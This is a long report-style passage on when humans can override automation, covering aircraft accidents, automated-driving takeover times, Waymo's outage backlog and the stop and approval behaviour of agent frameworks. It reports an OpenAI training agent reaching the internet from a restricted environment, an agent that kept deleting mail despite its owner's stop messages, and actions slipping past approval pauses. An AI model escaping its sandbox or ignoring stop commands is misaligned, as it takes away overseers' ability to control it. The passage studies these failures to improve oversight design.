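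The pilots had a separate control, a pair of cutout switches that disconnect the electric motor from the stabilizer. The previous evening, another crew had used them on the same aircraft and completed their flight. After the crash, Boeing told all crews to use them. When another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019, the pilots used the switches, which stopped MCAS.

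But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, leaving only a wheel beside the seats that turns the stabilizer through cables. The stabilizer was already well out of position, and the aircraft was very fast because the engines were still near takeoff thrust. Together these made the air load on the tail too great for the pilots to turn the wheel. They switched the electric trim back on and made two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they could not recover.

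The Ethiopian crew expected the cutout to give them back control. It took authority away from MCAS but left them without enough strength to reverse the trim MCAS had already applied. Disconnecting the autopilots at Nagoya had a similar result, although that crew could still have used the electric trim.

### Rules for overriding automation

After the Nagoya crash, US investigators recommended that the A300's autopilot disconnect when pilot input reaches a set amount, in every mode and at every altitude. They also recommended an alert whenever the stabilizer moves, whatever the source of the command. France made the 1993 modification mandatory in August 1994.

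The general rule came later. Rosenkrans reports that in 2006 the US, in step with Europe, amended section 25.1329, its regulation on autopilots and related systems, for the first time since 1964. The regulation now prohibits the autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the controls. It sets a similar requirement for automatic thrust and requires visual and audible warnings when the autopilot disengages.

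The regulation doesn't prescribe any one of the four rules. FAA guidance expects the autopilot to disengage when a pilot uses enough force to show that she means to overpower it, but not when she bumps the column while getting into her seat. A manufacturer can choose another design if it shows that the result is safe even when the pilot keeps pushing. An autopilot that quietly trims against her, as at Nagoya, would have difficulty meeting that standard. The guidance also covers the case where the autopilot disengages unexpectedly and leaves the pilot with an aircraft that is hard to control. If the autopilot has to hold an unusual control input for a long time, or if the trim nears its limit, an audible alert may be needed so that the pilot can take over before it disengages. Specialists call this "bark before bite", according to Rosenkrans.

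MCAS worked only in manual flight, so a rule about overriding the autopilot did not apply to it. Section 25.672, which covers systems that augment an aircraft's stability, is more relevant. It requires that pilots can initially counteract a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by deactivating the system or by moving the controls in the normal direction, such as pulling the column to raise the nose. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, to act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and never to move the stabilizer so far that pilots can't counter it with the column alone.

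### Brake-throttle override

A related problem arises in cars with electronic throttles, where both conflicting commands can come from the driver's pedals. In August 2009, four people died near San Diego when a floor mat trapped the accelerator of a Lexus. Toyota, the car's maker, then introduced a brake-throttle override, which gives the brake priority over the accelerator. If the driver brakes firmly while the accelerator is already down and the car is moving faster than about 5 miles per hour, the engine computer ignores the accelerator and returns the throttle to idle. Without the override, the brakes have to work against the engine, and a driver who pumps them at full throttle can use up the vacuum that boosts them.

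The US highway safety agency asked NASA engineers whether faulty electronics explained other reports of sudden acceleration in Toyotas. In February 2011 the engineers reported finding no electronic defect that could open the throttle widely enough to explain them, but added that this did not prove that no such defect existed. The highway agency had identified two mechanical causes, trapped pedals and sticking pedals, and it concluded that many drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury nevertheless found Toyota liable for a crash after experts testified that its software had defects.

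Brake-throttle override helps with both mechanical causes. It does not help drivers who press the accelerator when they mean to brake, because the computer receives no brake signal. To help them, the car would have to override the accelerator command, which is the only one it receives.

### Dekker and Woods's argument

Dekker and Woods argue that these aviation accidents are examples of a general risk. Their argument has five steps.

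1. An automated system acts on a model of the world and can't tell whether that model matches the world it is in. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned of such literal-minded machines in 1950.
2. The model will sometimes be wrong, because of bad sensor data, hidden interactions in software, or situations that nobody foresaw. Better engineering makes this rarer but can't rule it out.
3. The system then does what would be right in the modeled world, and the more authority it has, the more harm it can do in the real one.
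4. A person has to notice and redirect it. This is hard if the automation is silent, meaning that it shows little of what it is doing or will do next, and if the means of redirecting it are clumsy.
5. Organizations treat each accident as a separate design error with its own technical fix, so they leave the general weakness in place.

They conclude that every developer of powerful automation should treat its misbehavior as a top-level failure in risk analysis and testing, and should design the means of supervision from the start.

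The first three steps fit Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX well. They fit Nagoya less well, because the autopilots' sensor data about the aircraft was correct. The autopilots' only indication of the crew's intention was the selected mode, which did not match what the crew intended.

Qantas 72 is good evidence against relying only on a second sensor for MCAS, which is how many engineers would answer the fifth step. The A330 had three sensors, and its software still accepted a false value. Dekker and Woods also criticize people who define "the automation" as the software and then say that it worked as designed, since under that definition MCAS did not fail in either crash.

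The argument is weaker on costs. Dekker and Woods call the solution straightforward and say its short-term costs do not outweigh the long-term risks. They support this mainly with the losses from past accidents, which can't show how often powerful automation saved people from their own mistakes.

### When automation should overrule people

Pilots also act on models of the world that can be wrong. A disoriented pilot may be sure she is flying level when she is diving, and a fighter pilot in a hard turn may lose consciousness. In either case, the pilot can die if her commands always override the automation's.

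The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US F-16 fighters continually compares the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including one who had passed out in a dive. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. The system therefore acts briefly and at the last moment, and a conscious pilot can cancel the maneuver.

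Evidence for envelope protection, the kind of limit that the A330 has, is harder to collect because a prevented stall leaves no accident to investigate. One case is the Airbus A320 that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing thrust in both engines. US investigators found that the protections let the captain pull the sidestick fully back without risk of stalling, but also that the software had reduced the effect of his last nose-up inputs. Protection can also encourage pilots to take risks. The US government review that Learmount describes lists "possible overconfidence" in it as a cause of an A320 crash at a French air display in 1988.

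False activations are better documented. In more than 28 million flight hours, Qantas 72 was the only known case in which this flaw caused an A330 or A340 to pitch down. That is a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which the ATSB found acceptable under the certification standard for a hazardous event. The rate covers only this flaw and doesn't measure how many stalls the protections prevented.

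Whether automation should overrule a person depends on how often it is right when it acts. Let q be the share of its interventions that are justified, H the average harm that a justified one prevents, and F the average harm that a false one causes. Overruling people does more good than harm if

q × H > (1 − q) × F.

When emergencies are rare, q is low unless false alarms are even rarer. Suppose a protection is truly needed once in a million flight hours and a sensor fault triggers it once in 100,000. Even if the protection never misses an emergency, it will act wrongly ten times for every time it acts correctly. MCAS probably had this problem, since airline pilots seldom reach a high angle of attack in manual flight and it relied on only one sensor. Designers can also reduce F by making interventions weaker, shorter and easier to cancel. Boeing's redesign of MCAS did this and also raised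 q.

This is consistent with Dekker and Woods, who don't say that the human should always win, and it makes their fourth step more specific. A person who can see an intervention and cancel it lowers F, so supervision can help justify giving automation so much authority.

### Software agents

The four rules also describe how an agent handles its user's commands. Ending the process disconnects the agent. A message that reaches the model mid-run is closer to addition, because the new instruction joins the old ones in the context, and nobody can predict their combined effect. Permission checks limit what either the user or the agent can do. OpenClaw's short list of stop words worked as a separate control, which Summer Yue's longer messages apparently did not trigger.

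Her case also fits Dekker and Woods's first step. Language models understand far more context than autopilots do, but after the compaction the agent was acting on a record that no longer matched what she wanted.

The Nagoya and Ethiopian crashes show that a person who regains control may still be unable to undo what the automation did. Someone who corrects a file by hand while an agent keeps rewriting it is like the first officer at Nagoya, and stopping the agent won't restore the file. Revoking an agent's credentials can have the same drawback as the cutout switches in the Ethiopian crash if the owner needs that account to repair the damage. Giving the owner separate credentials would avoid this.

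The case for letting automation overrule people carries over less well from aircraft to AI agents. An aircraft has to keep flying, so somebody's command must always take effect, and the wrong one can be fatal within seconds. An email agent can usually stop without causing harm, so H is close to zero if it ignores a stop command, while F can be a deleted inbox. An agent halfway through a bank transfer or a database migration is a harder case, but letting it delay briefly to reach a clean stopping point gives it much less authority than letting it refuse to stop.

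A rule that human commands always take priority is safe only if the software agent can establish which human is giving the order. In a cockpit, whoever is holding the control column is almost certainly a pilot, but a message to an agent can come from anyone who gets access to the chat, like the impostor in Perez's study.

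## Takeover time: when the human acts too late for the override to matter

A command that takes priority over the automation still has to arrive in time. *Takeover time* runs from the moment a system needs or requests human control to the person's effective action. The person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it, and the action then needs time to take effect. Call these four delays T₁ to T₄. If an agent makes r changes a second until it stops, the number it completes in the meantime is

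N = r × (T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄).

Suppose an agent makes 2 changes a second. Its owner takes 60 seconds to notice a problem, 15 to decide what to do, and 10 to find her phone and send the stop command, and the program takes another 5 seconds to stop. The agent makes 180 changes in those 90 seconds. A better stop button that cuts the 10 seconds to 1 would prevent 18 of them. An alert that cuts the time to notice from 60 seconds to 10 would prevent 100. Limiting the agent to one change a second would prevent 90, and it would halve the number of changes however long the owner takes.

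The formula counts changes but doesn't weight them by harm. If an agent deletes a database with its first command, even a fast reaction comes too late, and only a check before the command runs could prevent the loss. The sum must also include every delay, including time lost to failed attempts to intervene, such as Summer Yue's typed orders.

Researchers who study automated cars compare the takeover time with a *time budget*, the time left until a collision or until the automation reaches its limits.

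### What the driving experiments measured

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. In each experiment, the car drove itself until it requested a takeover or a hazard appeared, and the researchers timed how long participants took to brake, steer or press a button. Almost all the experiments used simulators, and five used a real car. The experiments reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

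Two experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite help to explain this range. De Winter and colleagues told participants to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, which took them 0.87 seconds on average. Participants took 19.8 seconds when Politis and colleagues gave them a 60-second countdown. The first task required a quick response but no decision, and the second allowed plenty of time, so a designer can't tell from either figure how long a driver needs in an emergency.

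The same pattern appears when researchers vary only the time budget. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, reported these averages for the four most common budgets:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left to complete the maneuver |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
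| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Takeover time reflects drivers' motivation as well as their ability, so a slow average may mean that they saw no need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues want future research to address this distinction.

Other differences are easier to interpret. Within the same experiment, drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average than drivers with no other task, while those looking at something without holding it took only 0.29 seconds longer. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, and those who had their eyes closed beforehand took 1.19 seconds longer than alert ones, although each of these results comes from five or fewer studies.

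Drivers were also one second faster the second time they had to take over. That is a reason to practice, but it also makes average takeover times in the laboratory shorter than those to expect on the road. A driver on the road may have used the automation for months without an emergency, while participants in an experiment know they are likely to be tested.

### Why a fast reaction is not enough

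Researchers can time when a driver moves her eyes, looks at the road, gets her hands to the wheel, and first brakes or steers. These times don't measure whether she understood the situation or chose the right action, so a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after one second still has a short takeover time.

In a review of eleven studies, Radlmayr and Bengler found that drivers given more time to take over did so later but better. They considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another review suggested 10 seconds as adequate. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers who had to choose between braking and steering responded after 2.66 seconds on average, compared with 3.43 seconds for those who only had to hold the car steady on a straight road. Drivers responded sooner in the harder situations because those tended to be more urgent.

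Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could be much longer than the means in the 2019 study, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. If individual times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about one driver in 50 needs more than 7 seconds. A 7-second budget is more than twice that average, but in a fleet of a million cars it would still be too short for many drivers.

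Someone who ends a software agent's process within a second may likewise interrupt an operation that was safe to finish.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, was traveling at about 45 mph. The human operator behind the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone, although Uber's procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands and foot close to the controls, and take over in an emergency.

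The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and a camera facing the operator:

| Time before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of the SUV's path | Is looking down |
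| 1.5 seconds | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Is looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognizes an emergency and starts a one-second period without emergency braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

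The system had tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without predicting a collision. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady movement across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to predict where an unknown object might go, and it treated such objects as stationary.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, to prevent violent maneuvers in response to false alarms. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. If the system could still avoid the collision after that second, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce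 the force of an impact.

The delay used up almost all the remaining distance. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the SUV was 73 feet from the point of impact when the suppression began and only about 12 feet away a second later. The system limited its braking to 0.71 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity), and at that rate the SUV needed about 87 feet to stop. Tempe police found that the vehicle itself could average 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. Immediate full braking might therefore have narrowly prevented the collision.

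Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard during that second but gave her no signal that it had begun. She would have had to notice, decide and act within one second, and the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the crash. Few of the average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected are as short as one second, and those come from simple tasks such as braking at a stop sign.

The driver began to steer about a second after she looked up, well under the 2.72-second average in the experiments. She had already lost most of the time budget while looking at her phone. She steered first and braked too late to help.

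Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely by removing the second operator from each test vehicle and rarely checking what its operators were doing, although it recorded video of them. The NTSB found that poor oversight and an inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. Afterwards Uber restored the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

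### Tesla Autopilot

The Tempe operator was supervising a prototype, but millions of drivers have supervised Tesla's Autopilot, which adjusts the car's speed to traffic and keeps it in its lane. Drivers have to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in front of it although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

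NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this: at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, 5 to 10 seconds in 40, 2 to 5 seconds in 42, and less than 2 seconds in 8. More than half of these drivers thus had at least 5 seconds, nearly twice the average takeover time in the experiments. In a set of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

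These cases are all crashes, so they exclude every driver who took over successfully. They can't show how often drivers using Autopilot miss a hazard, or whether those drivers crash more often than others. NHTSA also found that Tesla did not learn of every crash, because its cars generally reported only those that set off devices such as airbags. But the cases show that drivers often had time to act and did not use it. Experiments that start timing at a loud alert largely leave out this delay.

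Another 111 crashes followed an override that the driver apparently did not intend or notice. If a driver turned the wheel with enough force, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control kept running, so the car held its speed with nobody steering, a case of mode confusion. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA analyzed in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

Autosteer's design may also have discouraged drivers from taking part in the steering. NHTSA found that Autosteer resisted manual corrections and then switched off. The other companies' systems that NHTSA tested paused when the driver steered and then resumed on their own, so drivers could make a small correction without cancelling the automation.

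NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had extensive control of the car but weak measures to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2.03 million vehicles for a software update intended to improve the warnings and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA opened a query in April 2024 to assess whether this remedy was adequate. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), almost 99 percent of the vehicles had received the update by January 2026, but this figure does not show whether drivers are now attentive.

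A separate investigation concerns Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires supervision. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) reported crashes in which the system did not detect that poor visibility had impaired it, or did not alert the driver in time to react. In each crash, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that usually comes before a possible recall, as Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) explains. Better driver monitoring would not fully solve this problem, because a system that doesn't detect its own limits can't warn the driver about them, and the driver then has to spot the hazard in the same poor visibility.

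### One supervisor, many requests

Unlike a driver, who supervises one car, a person who supervises several agents may be attentive and quick yet still respond late because she is busy with another request. The time a request waits for her adds to the total delay.

The simplest model of a queue has one supervisor, who handles requests in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of λ an hour (a Poisson process). The time she spends on each follows an exponential distribution, and while busy she handles an average of μ an hour. She is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of her time.

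If λ is less than μ, the queue settles into a long-run pattern. Let pₙ be the share of time with n requests in the system, including the one she is handling. The system has to move from n to n + 1 requests as often as it moves back, so λpₙ = μpₙ₊₁. Each pₙ is therefore ρ times the one before, and the average number of requests is ρ/(1 − ρ). Dividing this by the arrival rate gives the average time from a request's arrival to its completion:

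T = 1/(μ − λ).

For a supervisor who can handle 60 requests an hour, the results are:

| Requests arriving per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait plus handling | One request in 20 takes longer than about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 60 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

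In every row, she spends an average of one minute on each request, and the rest of the delay is waiting time. If each agent asks for approval three times an hour, she can supervise 18 agents with an average delay of 10 minutes. With 20 agents, the queue never reaches a stable length. She can shorten the queue by thinking less about each request, but then she has the same problem as a driver who reacts quickly without understanding the situation.

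The effect of this delay depends on whether the agent keeps working during it. If the agent waits for approval before each change, a 10-minute delay wastes 10 minutes. If the agent keeps making 2 changes a second while an alert sits in the queue, it completes 1,200 changes in that time.

The model is too optimistic for emergencies, because a single event can cause many requests at once. Suppose 120 requests arrive in one hour instead of the usual 30. The supervisor can handle 60 an hour, so 60 are still waiting at the end. Even if arrivals then drop back to 30 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour and takes another two hours to clear.

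### Waymo's backlog in San Francisco

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote human operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many cars sent requests at about the same time.

Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests began to rise well above normal, so operators took longer to respond and some cars remained at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or call them back.

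Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In more than 96 percent of them, the car then drove on by itself. Waymo said some stops had causes other than the outage, such as ordinary congestion. Only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the area during those hours, so the figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some accounts is apparently a count of stops.

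Most of the encounters with dark traffic lights went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. They had worked during smaller outages, but a safeguard that a few cars use occasionally can become a bottleneck when a large fleet needs it at once.

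In March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per operator, even if all 70 work at once. This ratio can be adequate on a normal day, when cars rarely ask for help and do so independently, but during the power cut the requests had a common cause.

People trying to get the cars out of the way also faced delays. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one was on hold for 53 minutes. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Waymo declined to tell city officials how long its disabled vehicles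 had obstructed traffic.

The order in which operators handle requests can matter too. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Releasing the car at the front of a jam may free several more, but helping one in the middle achieves nothing until those ahead of it move. A system that treats each request as independent can't take this into account.

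Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. By the queue formula, even a moderate reduction should help when operators are almost fully busy. In the example above, cutting arrivals from 54 to 45 an hour reduces the average delay from 10 minutes to 4. But the cars then make more decisions without a human check, so the benefit depends on how well they handle dark intersections.

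### Two and a half hours at OpenAI

A team can also lose most of the available time after it notices the problem. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent this. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timeline from the company's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside service, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

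The agent therefore had access for about 162 minutes, roughly 147 of them (90 percent) after a person acknowledged the alert. Instant detection would have saved only 12 minutes. The much larger delay came from deciding, acting or waiting for the action to take effect, and the timeline does not separate these.

This may have happened because staff assumed the automatic stop had worked. People who expect a machine to act have less reason to act themselves, as on Asiana flight 214. Acknowledging an alert confirms that someone has seen it, but can also silence it while the agent is still running. A monitoring system could avoid this by notifying people until it confirms that the run has ended.

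## What a stop command guarantees in agent software

A stop command that arrives in time can still leave work running, because an agent may have several actions in progress. A program's *stop semantics* are what a stop, pause, rejection or timeout guarantees about later side effects. A spinning icon that disappears when the user clicks Stop does not guarantee that the program can no longer send an email.

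People stop agents often enough for it to matter what a stop command guarantees. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) counted events in the logs of Crewroom, a desktop agent program he built. In about three weeks of one person's use, the agent finished at least 320 turns (a turn is all the work that follows one message), and the person stopped at least 40 others.

### How a framework runs a task

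Most developers supply the tools and use a framework, a software library such as LangGraph or the OpenAI Agents SDK, to run the agent loop.

A model's reply can contain several tool calls, and many frameworks run them at the same time. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026), for example, runs independent tools in parallel but runs calls to the same tool one at a time. In LangGraph, the developer can also define a graph of tasks, called nodes. LangGraph runs all the ready nodes in one round and starts the next round when they have finished.

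How a developer writes a tool affects whether the framework can cancel it. An asynchronous tool gives up control whenever it has to wait, such as for a server's reply, and the framework can cancel it at that point. A synchronous tool keeps control until it finishes. Frameworks often run such a tool on a worker thread, a separate line of execution in the same program, so that it doesn't hold up everything else. Python has no safe way to kill a thread from outside, so "cancelling" the tool usually means that the framework stops waiting for it while the thread keeps running.

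An approval can take minutes or days, so a framework that pauses for one saves the run's state and returns control to the application. According to documentation from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, a paused graph waits indefinitely for an answer, then reruns the paused node from the beginning, including any code before the pause.

### Four conditions

A user who presses Stop expects nothing more to happen, and one who requires approval for payments expects no payment before approving it. A researcher who tested six open-source frameworks in July 2026 turned these expectations into four conditions. An action *commits* when its effect appears outside the agent, for example when a mail server accepts an email.

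1. While an approval is pending, no action that requires approval commits.
2. A rejected action never commits.
3. An action commits at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
4. Once the program has reported a run as cancelled or timed out, no action from that run commits.

These conditions allow a thread to keep calculating after a cancellation, as long as none of its effects reach the outside world. They also allow an email sent just before the cancellation, because no condition requires the program to undo anything.

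If the user clicks Stop at time t₀, the program reports the cancellation at t₁, and the last action commits at t₂, the fourth condition requires only that t₂ ≤ t₁. It doesn't limit t₂ − t₀, the time after the click during which the agent can still do harm. A program that stops slowly can therefore meet the condition by waiting to report until its last action has committed. If it reports before then, it fails the condition, however quickly it stops.

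### An email that leaves while a payment waits

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier $4,000 and email the supplier that the money is on its way. The developer requires approval only for payments, and one reply from the model includes calls for both actions. The times below are invented, but the order of events follows the tests.

| Time | Payment | Email | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
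| 0 seconds | Starts | Starts | "Working" |
| 0.01 seconds | Reaches the approval step and pauses | Is connecting to the mail server | "Working" |
| 0.30 seconds | Is paused | Commits: the server accepts it | "Working" |
| 0.31 seconds | Is paused | Has left | "Paused. Approve payment of $4,000?" |
| 30 seconds | Never runs, because the user rejects it | Is in the supplier's inbox | "Rejected" |

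The email is sent before the user sees the question because the framework returns control to the application only after the email branch has finished. Deciding faster therefore can't stop the email. In LangGraph, the researcher tested five delays before the decision, from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action committed during the pause in all 20 trials at each delay. In another test, a real network request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

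A framework developer could defend this behavior as correct, since nobody asked for approval of emails and parallel work would be pointless if every branch had to wait for every other. The researcher agrees that unrelated branches should continue, but argues that an operator who attaches an approval to an irreversible action expects that action to wait. The payment did wait in this example, but the email depended on the payment and nothing in the program recorded this. The user could also reasonably read "Paused" as describing the whole run, when it described one branch, so this is mode confusion as well as a scheduling fault.

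### Tests of six frameworks

To test the frameworks themselves, the researcher replaced the model with scripts that made fixed requests, so any violation had to come from the framework and not from a model's odd decision.

| Framework | Parallel action commits during an approval pause | Action repeats after resumption | Action commits after cancellation | Action commits after a reported timeout |
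|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but the report comes late |
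| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if asynchronous | Yes |

All five tested frameworks with an approval step before actions let a parallel action bypass that step. They represent four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. The tested version of CrewAI asked for human feedback only after a tool had run, so it had no prior approval step to bypass.

In a further test, approval steps held back all later actions but not those in the same round. The researcher generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step. All 577 actions in the same round as that step ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the step on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later rounds.

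The repeated actions have a simpler cause: a paused LangGraph node restarts from the beginning when it resumes. If the node charges a customer's card and then pauses to ask whether to ship the goods, it charges the card again when the answer arrives. LangChain documents this behavior, but developers still have trouble with it. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer described nodes with code meant to run exactly once before a person checks the work. The developer's team had found an internal flag that turns on when a node resumes, but it also turns on during automatic retries, so it can't reliably distinguish the two. The remaining option was to split each node in two, with the work in the first and the pause in the second. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI SDK avoid the problem by saving the results of finished work along with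 the paused run.

Cancellation depends on details that a user can't see. The same tool may stop cleanly if it is asynchronous but run to completion if it is on a worker thread. In JavaScript, even the asynchronous version kept running. The OpenAI SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a synchronous tool, which is inconvenient but not misleading. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the late action has finished. This satisfies the fourth condition, but the caller has to wait past the deadline and the action still commits.

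Some frameworks have no time limit for a whole run. The researcher set a deadline in the surrounding program for LangGraph and Microsoft's framework, so those two results describe a common way of using the frameworks rather than a built-in feature.

Switching to sturdier software fixes only part of this. The researcher also tested Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes that records the result of each completed action. It did not repeat completed actions, but a parallel action still ran during a wait for approval, and some work continued after cancellations and timeouts. According to Temporal's documentation, cancellation depends on the running task responding to the request.

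Newer releases seem to work in much the same way. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation and code of seven frameworks and protocols in November and found that stopping work already in progress was mostly cooperative. Only killing the process forced the work to end. CrewAI still had no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and iterations. In LangGraph, cancelling a run stops its worker, but a tool call may already have started. Unlike the July tests, this was a survey of features, so it can't show whether particular faults remain.

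### How often models trigger the leak

The leak during approvals occurs only when a model requests an action needing approval and a harmless lookup in the same reply. To measure how often this happens, the researcher gave models ten tasks, 100 times each. In runs where the models called the action, GPT-4o combined it with a lookup 14 percent of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 2 percent and DeepSeek V4-flash never. The rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o combined the two in 75 percent of the runs of a cleanup task but never in a transfer task, where Claude did so in 34 percent.

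The researcher then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause a leak:

| Model | Runs | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 215 |

Every time a model produced the risky combination, the action committed during the pause. The scripted tests had already shown that LangGraph allows this when the approval and the consequential action are on parallel branches, and the test program always placed them that way. The 215 leaks (18 percent) therefore mainly measure how often these models combined requests on these three tasks. LangGraph would have held the action back if the approval had been directly in front of it.

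The models behaved differently on more ordinary work. The researcher ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, and recorded 431 replies with tool calls. The models often looked up several things at once but usually made changes one at a time. None of the 71 replies that included a change also included a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 replies that included a change, and Claude never did.

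The fault usually stays latent because models tend to request changes one at a time. The frameworks don't enforce this, and models don't do it on every task. Given five jobs that each consisted of two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both changes in one reply in all 500 runs. Jobs with more than one change are common. In τ-bench, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. A developer can therefore activate the fault by replacing the model, without changing the framework. Newer models may combine requests more or less often than GPT-4o.

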